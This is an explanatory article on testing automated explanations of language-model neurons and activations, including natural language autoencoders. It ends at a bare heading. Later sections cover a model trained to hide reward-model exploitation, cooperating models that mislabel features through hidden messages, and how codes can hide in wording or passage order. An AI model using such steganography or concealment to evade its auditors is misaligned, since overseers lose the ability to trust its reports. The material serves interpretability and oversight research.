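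If the logarithm of the explanation's probability rises from −40 to −37, the score is 3, and the explanation has become about 20 times as likely. One feature in the open model Gemma 2 9B made the model write words connected with reputation. This effect was easy to describe, but the texts on which the feature fired had no simple description, and its detection score was only 0.6.

A very strong intervention can make almost any feature look easy to explain, because the model may produce the same words whatever the prompt. Paulo and colleagues therefore compare only interventions that shift the model's output probabilities by the same amount.

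### Training the explainer and the simulator

The research organisation Transluce kept simulation but trained smaller models to do it cheaply. Choi, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Automatic Neuron Description*, covered all 458,752 neurons of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct in four steps:

1. The researchers had GPT-4o-mini write 50 candidate descriptions for each of 2,000 neurons, with strong positive and strong negative activations treated separately.
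2. A simulator, which they had trained from an 8-billion-parameter Llama model to predict activation levels directly, scored every candidate on 20 top excerpts and 5 random ones.
3. They trained GPT-4o-mini on the best candidate for each neuron, so that it would write good descriptions more often.
4. The trained explainer wrote 25 descriptions for each of the model's neurons, and the simulator again picked the best.

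Choosing among candidate explanations matters because their quality varies widely. For one neuron, the explanation "specific terms related to technical information or official documentation" scored 0.01, while one that listed word fragments such as "stab", "LAB" and "CAB" scored 0.86. The whole project cost about $21,000, or $0.046 per neuron.

On 100 neurons, the system's descriptions scored 0.61 on average and a human expert's scored 0.55. The expert could see the simulator's score and revise, but tried only about three descriptions per neuron, while the system chose from 25. The extra attempts may explain some of the difference. Selecting the best of 25 can also inflate a score. The researchers checked for this with fresh excerpts, and the average score differed by only 0.04.

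The choice of simulator made a much larger difference. When an untrained 70-billion-parameter Llama model simulated the activations, the same automatic descriptions scored 0.38 and the human ones 0.34. The automatic descriptions still scored higher, but a score of 0.61 is hard to interpret without knowing which simulator produced it. It also can't be compared directly with OpenAI's average of 0.15, because the subject model, the excerpts and the simulator all differed.

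Because the trained simulator learns from true activations, it may learn to associate certain phrases with activation patterns that no human reader would expect. Choi and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest training it on human predictions instead.

### Models that explain their own features

An explainer can also work without example texts. In *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2025) inserted the direction of a Llama-3.1-8B feature into an explainer's input, where a word's numbers would normally go. They trained the explainer to reproduce feature descriptions from Neuronpedia, a public collection, and tested it on 1,550 features it hadn't seen. *SAEVerbalizer* (2026) uses a similar method, with an adapter that translates features from one model for use in another.

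The researchers wanted to know whether a model explains itself better than another model can. These are the average correlations between simulated and true activations:

| Explainer | Sparse autoencoder features | Whole activations |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B (the subject model itself) | 0.451 | 0.497 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.406 | 0.211 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 0.395 | 0.126 |
| Llama-3.1-70B with a pre-trained translation layer | 0.452 | 0.338 |
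| Description of the most similar training feature | 0.337 | 0.389 |

The explainers had trained only on features, so the whole activations in the last column were a new kind of input. The larger Llama model needs a translation layer because its activations are longer lists of numbers. When the researchers trained this layer beforehand, the larger model did as well as the smaller one on features but still clearly worse on whole activations. Part of the smaller model's advantage therefore seems to come from not needing a translation layer. Li and colleagues also found that explainers did better when their activations were more similar to the subject model's.

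Self-explanation also needs fewer examples. With 0.8% of the training features, Llama-3.1-8B reached 71% of its final performance, compared with 35% for Qwen3-8B.

These last figures come from a grader, GPT-4.1-mini, which compared each new description with the existing one. Its marks agreed with people's on 81% of 200 samples. When the researchers examined 100 descriptions it had marked zero, they attributed only 27 of the zeros to the explainer. Most of the others involved faulty reference descriptions, inconsistent grading or features that fired too rarely to be predictable. The reference descriptions scored 0.433 in simulation, slightly below the 0.451 scored by descriptions from the model trained on them. A low mark from such a grader may therefore be due as much to a faulty reference as to a poor explanation.

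### How a natural language autoencoder works

Anthropic's NLA, published in May 2026, explains a whole activation at a single token. Its two parts, a verbalizer and a reconstructor, both start as copies of the subject model. The verbalizer receives a fixed prompt to describe an activation, with the activation itself inserted in place of one token, and writes four or five short passages. The reconstructor, which stops at the layer the activation came from, reads these passages. It then multiplies its own activation at the last token by a learned matrix and adds a learned vector to estimate the original activation.

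Fraser-Taliente and colleagues first scale every activation to length 1. If h is the original activation and ĥ the reconstruction, the loss, which training is meant to reduce, is

loss = average of ‖h − ĥ‖²

They report the quality of the reconstruction as variance explained, which compares this loss with the error from always guessing the average activation h̄:

variance explained = 1 − loss / (average of ‖h − h̄‖²)

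If guessing the average gives an error of 0.50 and the NLA gives 0.15, the variance explained is 0.70. A value of 1 means perfect reconstruction, and 0 means no improvement on guessing the average.

Training can't start from plain copies of the subject model, because the verbalizer has never seen an activation from a later layer in the place of a word and writes nonsense when given one. The researchers cut off texts at random points and had Claude Opus 4.5 describe what a language model would represent internally at each point to predict the next words. The verbalizer learned to produce these summaries from the activations at the cut-off points, and the reconstructor learned to produce the activations from the summaries. After this stage, the variance explained was typically 0.3 to 0.4.

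Claude wrote the summaries from the text without access to the activations, so they are guesses about what the subject model represents. The researchers acknowledge that using them introduces unknown biases. The summaries also affect the NLA's style, since the verbalizer keeps writing short paragraphs with topic headings throughout later training.

The next stage is reinforcement learning, which needs no summaries. The verbalizer writes explanations for a batch of activations and gets a higher reward the closer the reconstructions are to the originals. In the NLAs for open models, training compares several explanations of the same activation. The reconstructor also trains on each batch, with the explanations as inputs and the original activations as targets. A penalty for moving too far from the style of the first stage helps keep the text readable.

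This raised the variance explained to between 0.6 and 0.8 in the NLAs the researchers evaluated. Each doubling of the number of training steps added about the same amount. For Gemma-3-27B, an open model, going from 0.38 to 0.71 took a day and a half on 16 H100 processors. Using an NLA also takes a lot of computation, because it writes about 500 tokens to explain the activation at one token. The researchers consider it impractical to explain every token of a transcript longer than about 10,000 tokens.

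An NLA that explains more variance isn't necessarily more useful. The NLA for Claude Opus 4.6 explained less variance throughout training than those for two smaller Claude models, yet it did best on four of five tests of whether explanations contained known information. This comparison is hard to interpret because the subject models differed, but variance explained is safer for tracking one NLA through training than for ranking several.

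### General claims and single activations

A simulator and a reconstructor both turn text back into numbers, but they test different kinds of claim. "Fires on the names of cities" is a general claim about a neuron, and an evaluator can test it on any number of new texts. If the neuron doesn't fire on "Lisbon", or does fire on "Tuesday", the score falls. An NLA explanation describes what the subject model represents at one token of one text. The reconstructor tests it against that activation alone, and the next token gets a new explanation. Variance explained is an average over many such pairs, so it measures how well the two models work together, not whether any particular explanation is good.

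The two scores also use different scales. A correlation of 0.7 between simulated and true activations accounts for about half of the variation (0.7² = 0.49), while an NLA with a variance explained of 0.7 accounts for 70% of it. Squaring the correlation still doesn't make the scores equivalent, because one covers a single neuron across many tokens and the other covers whole activations.

Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, argue that a good reconstruction shows only that the text contained enough information to rebuild the activation. The text may still describe the activation incorrectly, because the loss measures the difference between two lists of numbers, not whether the text is true. The reconstructor is also never trained to choose between a true explanation and a false one.

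In *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, Denamganaï (2026) tested how much this matters for one publicly released NLA, using the NLA's own reconstructor to compare explanations. An activation's own explanation beat explanations of activations from other conversations in all 320 comparisons. It beat a version of itself with one claim made false only 60.2% of the time in 35 cases, too few to rule out guessing.

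## Testing whether a high-scoring explanation is true

An explanation can predict activations well on the excerpts in a scoring test and still be wrong about other texts. It can also correctly describe when a neuron fires but give a false idea of what the neuron does. The tests below are in roughly increasing order of the resources they need, so an evaluator can stop as soon as an explanation fails one that matters for its intended use.

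### Testing on ordinary text

Most explanation scores come from excerpts chosen to contain many firings, which are much rarer in ordinary text. Suppose that an explanation predicts 90% of a neuron's firings and gives a false alarm on 5% of the tokens where the neuron doesn't fire. On a balanced test with 1,000 tokens of each kind, the precision (the share of predicted firings that really occur) is

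900 / (900 + 50) ≈ 95%

If the neuron fires on one token in a thousand, a million tokens of ordinary text contain 1,000 firings and 999,000 other tokens. The precision of the same explanation is then

900 / (900 + 49,950) ≈ 1.8%

The correlation between predicted and true activations also falls sharply. If all firings are equally strong and the simulator predicts only "fires" or "doesn't fire", the correlation drops from 0.85 on the balanced test to 0.12 on ordinary text.

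For half of the predicted firings to be real, the false-alarm rate would have to be about 0.09%. Checking a rate this low takes a lot of text. If the simulator gives no false alarms on 3,000 tokens, the true rate could still be 0.1%, and as few as 47% of its predicted firings could be real.

The evaluator can run the simulator on samples instead of a million tokens. To do this, the evaluator first runs the subject model on a large random body of text and counts how often the neuron fires. The evaluator then runs the simulator on a sample of tokens where the neuron fired and a sample where it didn't, and weights the two error rates by how common each kind of token is.

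### Sentences that should and shouldn't make a neuron fire

Random text has its own weakness, because it rarely contains near misses. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* gives the example of a neuron that fires only on "2000" but is explained as firing on "the years 2000 and 2001". OpenAI scored explanations on ten excerpts, five with the strongest firings and five random ones. The first five all contain "2000". If one excerpt in 10,000 contains "2001", the chance that any of the random ones does is 0.05%. The explanation will almost certainly get a perfect score, even though it is wrong about "2001".

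To catch such errors, the researchers treated each explanation as a claim that the neuron fires on all words and phrases that fit it, and only on those. They drew 300 of the roughly 1,700 neurons whose explanations had scored at least 0.8. To test whether a neuron fired on everything that fitted its explanation, they had GPT-3.5 list 20 fitting words or phrases and write a sentence around each. To test whether it fired on anything else, they searched a large collection of texts for passages on which the neuron fired, and had GPT-3.5 judge whether the words it fired on fitted the explanation. The researchers then checked the sentences by hand, found over 95% of them valid, and removed the wrong and ambiguous ones.

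This test produced the precision of 0.64 and recall of 0.50 mentioned earlier. A neuron explained as "days of the week" fired on "Wednesday" but not on "Thursday". GPT-4's explanation of another neuron covered words such as "negligible" and "minor", but the neuron also fired on "drastic" and "major". The explanations did contain real information. Their average F1, which combines precision and recall, was 0.56 when they were paired with the correct neurons and zero when they were paired with random ones. But the correlation between F1 and OpenAI's score was only 0.1, perhaps partly because all 300 explanations had an OpenAI score of at least 0.8, so those scores varied little.

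The test counts a rare phrase as much as a common one, so its precision may differ from the precision on ordinary text. The evaluator must also decide what an explanation covers. More than 30% of OpenAI's explanations contain the phrase "related to", and such wording can be vague. For example, "mentions of pizza and related food items" might include only pizza ingredients or all Italian food. The evaluator should settle such questions before looking at the activations, or it will be tempting to choose the reading that fits them.

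### Swapping activations to test causes

Even an explanation that correctly predicts every time a neuron fires may not describe anything the subject model uses. To test this, the same researchers swapped activations between prompts. Given "The year after 2023 is", the model should answer 2024. If a neuron carries the year, replacing its activation with its activation from "The year after 2000 is" should change the answer to 2001.

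The researchers ran such tests for four groups of explanations (numbers, verbs, time expressions and locations), covering about 80,000 neurons in total. The tasks included converting units, changing the tense of a verb and naming a country's capital. For each task, they swapped the activations of neurons with a relevant explanation and counted how often the answer changed as predicted. They did the same with randomly chosen neurons and with neurons whose activations on the test sentences tracked the concept most closely.

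On most tasks, editing the neurons that GPT-4's explanations picked out had about as much effect as editing random ones. Neurons with explanations about numbers had more effect than random ones, but far less than neurons whose activations tracked the concept.

This doesn't prove that the explanations were wrong about when the neurons fire. The researchers found no task on which swapping a single neuron changed the model's behaviour, so even a perfect explanation of one neuron would probably have failed the test. But the focus on individual neurons can't account for the whole result. In the first layer, swapping the 20% of neurons that best tracked the concept had 80% of the effect of swapping the entire layer, and the explanations mostly failed to identify those neurons.

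### A control that should fail

Another test is to run the whole procedure on an untrained model. If its features score equally well, a high score can't be evidence that a feature reflects something a model learned.

Heap, Lawson and colleagues ran this control in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025, published at ICLR 2026). They used Pythia, a family of open models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and trained sparse autoencoders on the activations of each model and several randomised versions of it. One version had the model's weights from before training. In others, the researchers replaced the trained weights with random numbers of the same average and spread. They either randomised the embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent the input tokens, as well or left them as trained.

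In another comparison, the trained model received fresh random noise in place of every token. Explanations should fail completely here, because the same word never produced the same input twice.

For each sparse autoencoder, a 70-billion-parameter Llama model explained 100 random features and scored the explanations by fuzzing (judging whether the right tokens are marked). In the largest Pythia model, features from the trained and randomised versions got overlapping scores, while features from the noise comparison scored close to chance. Reconstruction quality was also often similar for trained and randomised models. In the smallest model, however, the randomised versions scored noticeably lower.

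The explanations may still be true despite these results. A random network turns each token into its own pattern of numbers, so a sparse autoencoder can find a feature that fires only on "nature". The explanation "fires on the word 'nature'" is then both true and very easy to simulate. But the feature reflects the input text rather than anything the model has learned about nature.

Heap and colleagues found a difference of this kind when they measured how widely each feature's firings were spread across tokens. In random models, features tended to fire on one token or a few. In the trained model, features in later layers were less tied to particular tokens. The averages were similar even though the kinds of feature differed, and the researchers say that sparse autoencoders may capture much more from trained models than from random ones. They also cite two earlier studies where the difference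 was clear, one comparing trained and random single-layer models and the other using models trained on chess games.

An evaluator who runs this control should compare features from the two models that are equally tied to single tokens. If the trained model still scores no higher than the control, its score is not evidence of learned features. An average over all features can't show this, because it also depends on how many easy features each model has.

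Randomising the sparse autoencoder instead of the subject model raises similar doubts. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and Dontsov (2026) fixed either the feature directions or the pattern of firings at random values. These versions scored 0.87 for interpretability, compared with 0.90 for fully trained ones. On a test of causal editing, they scored 0.73 and the fully trained ones 0.72, so a successful intervention also needs to be compared with a random baseline. On artificial data with known true features, three of four leading designs found only 7–9% of the features while explaining about 71% of the variance.

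Some measures pass this kind of control. *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (2026) tested several on image models, using pictures that people had labelled with concepts. Scores for how well features matched the labelled concepts fell sharply when untrained or random features replaced the trained ones, but another measure hardly changed.

### Checking the statements in an NLA explanation

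An NLA explanation contains many separate statements about one activation, and the score applies to all of them together. Denamganaï describes a similar system by Chalnev whose explanations identified the right activation among 1,000 candidates 95.7% of the time. Chalnev didn't take this as proof that the explanations were good. *How robust are natural language autoencoders* reports that an NLA that starts training on implausible statements can reconstruct activations nearly as well as an ordinary one.

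Many statements are about the text that the subject model was reading, so an evaluator can check them directly. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used Claude Haiku 4.5 to do this and found that statements about themes were true more often than statements about details such as names and quotations. For a text about Korean history, for instance, the NLA correctly described records of the Joseon dynasty but also named the dynasty's official chronicle, the *Joseon Wangjo Sillok*, which the text didn't mention. Most false statements were related to the text's topic in this way.

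The researchers also looked for signs that a statement is true when nobody can check it directly. They ran the NLA on the last ten tokens of each text and found that statements in the final explanation were more likely to be true if they also appeared in earlier ones. This check is easy to use, but the ten explanations aren't independent evidence, because the same verbalizer generates them all from similar activations and can repeat a plausible mistake.

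Another possible sign that a statement is true is how much worse the reconstruction gets without it. On average, deleting true statements worsened reconstruction more than deleting false ones, and deleting false but relevant statements worsened it more than deleting unrelated ones. However, these differences were too noisy to show whether a particular statement was true.

All three findings come from statements about the text. An auditor usually cares more about statements such as "the model suspects a test", which have no answer key. The same signs may work for these statements, but these experiments can't confirm it.

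*Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (Lek, Xia and colleagues, 2026) measured how common unsupported statements are in the four NLAs that Anthropic released for open models. A language model split each explanation into single claims and compared them with the source text. Between 76% and 93% of the claims either contradicted the text or had no support in it. For example, one source text says that Jonn Hart is the stage name of Di'Jonn Grizzell. The explanation, from an NLA for a Qwen model, correctly indicates that the text reveals a real name, but gives that name first as Kristopher Ellis and then as Tracy Ellzell.

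The figure probably overstates how often the explanations are wrong about the activation. For example, a correct statement about what the model predicts will come next may have no support in the text so far. The explanations were still informative, since another model given only the explanation could pick the true continuation of the text from ten candidates 97% to 99% of the time.

It is unclear whether longer training makes explanations less truthful. For Anthropic's Claude NLAs, the rate of false statements stayed roughly flat. When Lek and colleagues repeated the training on three open models, better reconstruction correlated with more problems (0.78 to 0.96). But their index of problems combines unsupported claims with writing defects, so these correlations don't measure falsehood alone.

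### Checking against behaviour and training data

If an explanation describes something the subject model uses, editing the explanation should let researchers change the model's behaviour predictably. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues gave Opus 4.6 the first line of a couplet, which ended in "grab it". The NLA explanation at the end of that line included the word "rabbit", and the model then wrote a second line about a starving rabbit. The researchers replaced "rabbit" with "mouse", "habit" with "house" and "carrots" with "cheese" in the explanation. They then used the edited explanation to change the model's activation at that point, as in the test with rewards for even numbers.

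When the edit was strong enough, the model stopped rhyming with "rabbit", and "mouse" and "house" became its most common endings. This worked about half the time, and some of the new lines were garbled. The result supports the general claim that the model was planning a rhyme about a rabbit. It doesn't support every detail, because the researchers changed all the mentions together, and the NLA explanations for this poem also referred to earlier lines that didn't exist. Adding a direction made from text about mice might also make "mouse" more likely even if the model had no plan. The test with even numbers avoids this problem, because that edit added no mention of odd numbers.

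A more independent check is to look for the cause an explanation suggests. Early versions of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English messages in Russian or another language. In one case, NLA explanations mentioned Russian well before the word "vodka" appeared in the message, and the model still answered in Russian when the researchers changed "vodka" to "champagne". In five transcripts, each with a different language, the explanations kept mentioning the language the model later used and almost never mentioned other foreign languages.

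The researchers suspected that some training examples combined a translated English question with an answer left in its original language. They searched the training data and found such examples. This strongly supports the hypothesis, because the faulty examples exist whether or not the NLA is reliable. But this is a selected success, and the paper doesn't report how many NLA-inspired hypotheses failed.

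When the cause isn't in the training data, researchers can check the explanation with another interpretability method. In one test, a tool returned 492 for a sum whose answer was 491, and Opus 4.6 reported 491 without mentioning the conflict. The NLA explanations suggested that the model had worked out the answer before calling the tool. Attribution graphs, which estimate how much individual features affect an output, also showed the model relying more on its earlier answer than on the tool's.

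### Changing one claim at a time

Deleting "a king named Jungjong" from an explanation removes the mention of a king as well as his name. Dingeto (2026), in *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, therefore replaced single details with false alternatives, such as another king's name, and left everything else unchanged. If the reconstruction barely changes, it didn't depend on that detail.

Dingeto measured reconstruction quality on a scale where 0 is the similarity to unrelated activations and 1 is a perfect match, and calculated

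grounding = quality with the original claim − quality with the changed claim

A claim counts as grounded if this drop exceeds a threshold. On the released NLA for Qwen2.5-7B, explanations of web text had an average quality of 0.84. Of 1,517 specific claims that a language model picked out as salient, 4.2% were grounded at a threshold of 0.02, 2.1% at 0.05 and 1.6% at 0.10.

The edits have to be precise. One model that Dingeto tried as an editor made valid edits only 68% of the time and often rewrote the surrounding words too, which made about seven times as many claims look grounded. The final results used edits from Gemma-4-12B, which were valid 99% of the time.

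The explanations kept 89% of their reconstruction quality when Dingeto paraphrased them but only 4% when he masked the content words. The reconstructor therefore seems to rely on the general meaning and hardly at all on most individual details. One reason may be that the activations don't contain the details. Probes, which are simple classifiers that read the activations directly, recovered specific facts about a third as well as the general topic.

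Dingeto stresses that 2% is a lower bound, because the reconstructor responds weakly even to information that the activation contains. In a control where the topic was known to be present, the method recovered it only 28% of the time. An ungrounded claim can also be true. For example, the verbalizer might correctly guess a name from the topic, and the reconstructor might not respond to it. A high score is therefore almost no evidence for a typical detail, but the 2% figure does not show that 98% of the details are false.

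Conversely, in experiments with invented stories, some claims were false even though the reconstruction depended on them, so an evaluator has to check truth separately from grounding. Generating more explanations and keeping the best one doesn't solve the problem. When Dingeto had a language model choose the most truthful of five explanations, the share of false claims fell only from 74.7% to 68.8%.

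### Two attempts to make explanations more truthful

Since most of the released NLA's missing details weren't readable from the activation, Dingeto proposed changing the subject model. His method, RECAP, adds small predictors that read chosen facts from the model's activations during training:

training loss = language-modelling loss + *w* × predictors' loss

Here *w* sets how much the predictors count. The model learns to keep the chosen facts in a form a simple probe can read, so an auditor can compare an explanation with the probe. Dingeto trained new probes for the check because the original predictors might have adapted to the model.

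In the invented stories, newly trained NLAs stated the chosen facts correctly almost every time. On Pythia-160M, the facts were which of 64 words had recently appeared, and the verbalizer's statements about them were true 44–46% of the time, compared with about 6% without RECAP. The probe was more reliable than the verbalizer. Given one true and one false claim, it rated the true one higher about 96% of the time, compared with 82% without RECAP. Dingeto also tested the probe by replacing true words with false ones chosen to keep the reconstruction score high. These edits avoided about 87% of the score penalty that a random false word would cause, but the probe still ranked true claims above false ones 95% of the time, whereas without RECAP it did no better than chance.

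RECAP makes only the chosen facts easier to check, and an auditor looking for an unknown motive wouldn't know which facts to choose. For words outside the chosen list, the probe did no better with RECAP than without it. An auditor can't add RECAP to a finished model without further training, and most of the benefit disappeared within 250 steps of ordinary training without the predictors. Tracking 64 words had no clear effect on the model's language ability, but tracking 512 did. A probe may also read a fact that plays no part in the model's behaviour. The largest model in these tests had 160 million parameters.

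In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) left the subject model, Qwen3-8B, unchanged. They trained NLAs for it as usual, but for the last 50 steps they added a reward for statements a language model could verify against the text and a penalty for false ones. The share of accurate statements rose substantially, with little loss on most other tests. When they used the reward throughout training, the explanations became vague and full of hedges. The reward also applies only to what the text can confirm, so it may not make statements about the subject model's internal processing more accurate.

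### What an unreliable explanation can still find

Despite their false details, NLA explanations helped an AI agent investigate a deliberately misaligned model. Researchers had given a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 documents about an invented Oxford study, which listed 52 biases supposedly shared by the reward models used in training. They then trained it to exploit 47 of these biases and hide this. For example, it put chocolate in recipes because, according to the study, reward models favour this.

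Claude Sonnet 4.6 acted as the auditor. It could talk to the model and, depending on the test, use an NLA, a sparse autoencoder or a search of the training data. To succeed, it had to discover that the model had learned that its odd habits exploited documented biases in reward models. With an NLA, the auditor could do this without access to the training data. In a typical success, it asked for a recipe, noticed that it included chocolate and found NLA explanations that described this behaviour as a known reward-model bias. Sparse autoencoders didn't reliably help. They revealed individual habits, such as adding chocolate, but not the idea that connected them.

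The advantage depended on the set-up. When the agent could search just the collection that contained the invented study, it usually found the study that way, and the NLA didn't help. NLAs also didn't significantly increase the number of odd habits the agent found. An NLA trained on a later layer mentioned particular biases but not reward models.

The source of the successful explanations is also uncertain. The verbalizer started as a copy of the misaligned model, so its weights already held some information about the invented study before it received any activation. When an activation suggested chocolate, the verbalizer might have drawn the study from its own weights. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues interpret the result as bringing out knowledge hidden in the model. That was enough for this audit, but it doesn't show that the misaligned model was representing the study when the activation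 was recorded.

An auditor can work with unreliable explanations because a false lead wastes only the time needed to check it. The agent read explanations at many tokens and could look for a recurring idea, then question the model about it. Invented names and quotations can make a single explanation unreliable, but they do less harm when the auditor is looking for an idea that recurs across many.

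Bazzani and Mossing found a similar benefit in a simpler test. They asked Qwen3-8B about an author's age or native language, or the period when a book was written. For almost every wording of the question, it answered more accurately from NLA explanations of a few of its own activations than from the text. The much stronger Claude Opus 4.8 did far better from the text alone, so an NLA may add less when the subject model can already report what it knows.

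Explanations seem less useful for predicting the effects of a change. Bazzani and Mossing cite a study by Karvonen and colleagues in which several methods, including NLAs, were no better than the transcript alone at predicting whether an edit to the prompt would change a model's behaviour. If an explanation suggests that one word in a prompt caused a strange reply, the auditor still has to test this by changing the word and running the model again, as Anthropic's researchers did with "vodka".

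## Looking for hidden messages in explanations

An explanation can also get a high score because it contains a hidden message that only another model can read. Researchers call this steganography. A person may find such an explanation clear and plausible without learning why it scored well.

### Why the score allows them

No human takes part in the scoring, so any text that makes the simulator or the reconstructor produce the right numbers gets a high score, whatever it means in English. Suppose a verbalizer writes "this text is about gardening" for activations from conversations about tax, and the reconstructor has learned to turn that sentence into an activation typical of tax conversations. The reconstruction will be good, so training will make the verbalizer more likely to write the sentence again.

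Denamganaï compares NLA training to the signalling games that the philosopher David Lewis described. One player sees something and sends a signal, the other acts on the signal, and both win if the action fits what the first player saw. A signal means whatever the two players have settled on. The verbalizer and the reconstructor develop shared meanings during training, but the auditor who later reads the explanations can only assume that the words have their usual meanings.

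### Codes that models use on purpose

The simplest case is a code that someone teaches a model deliberately. Roger and Greenblatt (2023), in *Preventing Language Models from Hiding Their Reasoning*, trained GPT-3.5 to answer political questions in line with the user's views. The user gave only their birth year and whether they had liked the president elected when they were a certain age. To infer the user's views, the model first had to work out the election year.

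The researchers assigned a bland opening sentence to each of 18 election years and trained the model to begin its answer with the right one. A reader would see an empty phrase about weighing the facts, but the model could use it as a code for the year. Its answers matched the user's views 80% of the time, compared with 54% when it answered directly. Random opening sentences didn't help, so the improvement came from the code. In two of six training runs, however, the model didn't learn to use the code accurately.

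Lermen, Dziemian and Pérez-Campanero Antolín (2025) found in *Deceptive Automated Interpretability* that cooperating language models could mislabel features and still get high explanation scores by using hidden messages.

### Codes that arise from joint training

Two networks that train together can develop a code nobody intended when one has to recover what the other has encoded. Roger and Greenblatt cite an early example from 2017, an image model called CycleGAN, which was trained to turn one kind of image into another and then back into a match for the original. CycleGAN learned to hide information about the original in the intermediate image, in a form too subtle to notice, which made the reconstruction more accurate.

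Something similar happened in early NLA experiments. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues skipped the initial training on summaries, the variance explained kept rising in some runs even as the text degenerated into something the reconstructor could use but a person couldn't read. They added the initial training for this reason. Garbled text is at least easy to notice, so an auditor would know not to rely on it.

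### Ordinary words that acquire a private meaning

Joint training can also change what ordinary words mean to the two models while the text stays fluent. Dingeto showed this with small models trained on invented stories. Each story filled the same template with a name, a place, an object, an activity and an ending, so it was easy to check whether an explanation was true.

In one story, Mia is in a forest with a compass. The verbalizer wrote that she was at the market with a mirror, yet the reconstruction scored 0.94, where 1 is perfect. Replacing "market" with another place lowered the score by 0.10, and replacing "mirror" lowered it by 0.11. Replacing "Mia", which was correct, lowered it by only 0.01. The verbalizer also wrote that Mia went on to paint, and replacing "paint" lowered the score by 0.14. But the story mentions her activity only after the point where Dingeto recorded the activation,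 so the activation couldn't have contained it. The reconstructor must have used the word "paint" to recover some other information.

Such private meanings appeared in all five runs of ordinary NLA training. For the affected parts of the template, the share of words that the reconstruction depended on was 30 to 80 percentage points higher than the share that were true. Pythia-160M without RECAP showed signs of the same thing. Its reconstruction depended on 48% of the verbalizer's words, although only 6% of them were true.

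An auditor could easily mistake a private meaning for an ordinary error. The word "market" in a story about a forest contributed to the score, but it looks like a wrong detail that just didn't lower it.

### How much a short text can hide

Even without a single odd word, an explanation has room for a hidden message. Ten sentences can appear in

10 × 9 × 8 × … × 1 = 3,628,800

different orders. If two models agree on what each order stands for, the order alone can distinguish 3,628,800 cases. That is about 22 bits, where one bit is a choice between two possibilities. GPT-2 XL has 307,200 neurons, so the order of ten sentences could identify any one of them with plenty to spare. A simulator that had memorised the neurons' activations could then predict them well, even if all ten sentences were about the weather.

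An NLA explanation has only four or five passages. Five passages can appear in 120 orders, so their order can encode about 7 bits. The wording can encode much more. If a text has 20 places where either of two words would do equally well, there are 1,048,576 possible combinations, which can encode another 20 bits.

Some of the most important messages are very short. One bit is enough to signal whether a model suspects that it is being tested.

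### The rewriting test

To look for hidden messages, an evaluator can rewrite explanations so that their meaning stays the same but their form changes:

1. The evaluator scores a sample of explanations in the usual way.
2. Another model paraphrases them, shuffles their passages or translates them into another language.
3. The evaluator checks that the rewritten versions still contain the same information.
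4. The original simulator or reconstructor reads the rewritten versions, and the evaluator compares the scores.

Suppose an NLA's variance explained is 0.70 with the original explanations, 0.67 after paraphrasing them and 0.45 after shuffling their passages. The order of the passages means little to a human reader, so the drop of 0.25 after shuffling suggests that the order carried hidden information.

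The third step matters because a careless paraphrase can lose ordinary information as well as a hidden code. *A Decision-Theoretic Formalisation of Steganography With Applications to LLM Monitoring* (2026) includes such a check for summaries of people's finances and employment. A model compared 600 originals with their paraphrases and judged whether the content was preserved. Some paraphrases were vague or left out details such as high expenses, which made the model that used them more likely to accept an applicant. Without the check, a researcher might have attributed that change to the removal of a hidden code.

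Unfamiliar wording can also lower the score, since the reconstructor has trained on only one style of text. The evaluator can account for this by running the test at several points in training. If paraphrasing lowers the score by 0.03 at the start and 0.15 at the end, the two models have probably come to rely on particular wording.

To measure how well paraphrasing removes codes, Roger and Greenblatt built several, used them to hide random bits in answers, had GPT-3.5 paraphrase the answers, and tried to read the bits back. Some codes carried many bits before paraphrasing, but paraphrasing almost always left fewer than 2 bits per answer, or about 3 bits per kilobyte of text. At that rate, a 500-token NLA explanation (roughly two kilobytes) could still hide about 6 bits after paraphrasing. Roger and Greenblatt also warn that the capability gap between the model that hides information and the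 one that paraphrases may grow. The paraphraser has to be too weak to understand the code, or it might preserve the code, but a much weaker model may also damage the text.

### What rewriting showed about released and internal NLAs

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues ran the test on NLAs for three Claude models. Shuffling the passages, paraphrasing them and translating them into French each reduced the variance explained only slightly, and the loss didn't grow over training. The researchers concluded that there was little evidence of steganography.

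Two other kinds of rewriting caused much larger losses, which may have grown late in training. One made the explanation coherent by removing contradictory claims, and the other condensed it to two or three sentences. Both remove information, so the researchers expected a loss and didn't count it as clear evidence of a code. This reasoning is convincing for the summaries but less so for the contradictions. A person can't believe two contradictory claims, yet the reconstructor apparently does better when it has both. The claims might simply express the subject model's uncertainty between two possibilities, or the reconstructor might get information from them that a person wouldn't, and the test can't distinguish these two cases.

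Outside researchers also found no clear sign of a code in the wording of explanations from released NLAs for Qwen2.5-7B. Dingeto found that explanations kept 83% of their reconstruction quality when he replaced some words with synonyms, slightly less than after a full paraphrase, and 85% when he masked function words such as "the" and "of". Shuffling all the individual words left only 37%, but shuffling also destroys the ordinary meaning, so the drop isn't evidence of a code.

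Denamganaï compared how much the score fell when an explanation was paraphrased and when it was replaced with an explanation of a different conversation. The drop from paraphrasing was only 2.1% as large. For example, if an NLA's own explanation scored 0.90 and another conversation's scored 0.40, paraphrasing would lower the score by about 0.01. However, the paraphrasing model came from the same family as the NLA, so it may have tended to use wording that the reconstructor handled well.

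These results describe NLAs after limited training. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues think stronger optimisation would probably lead to steganography eventually, although they haven't observed it in their main runs. The garbled early runs support this view because they show that the score can rise without readable text.

The main safeguards are the initial training and the penalty for drifting away from its style. Šekrst and Geld explain that the penalty grows as the verbalizer's next-token probabilities move away from those it had after the initial training. This discourages garbled text but probably does less to prevent private meanings, because if the verbalizer gave "forest" and "market" similar probabilities after that training, consistently choosing the wrong one adds little to the penalty.

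### Teaching an NLA to talk about Carthage

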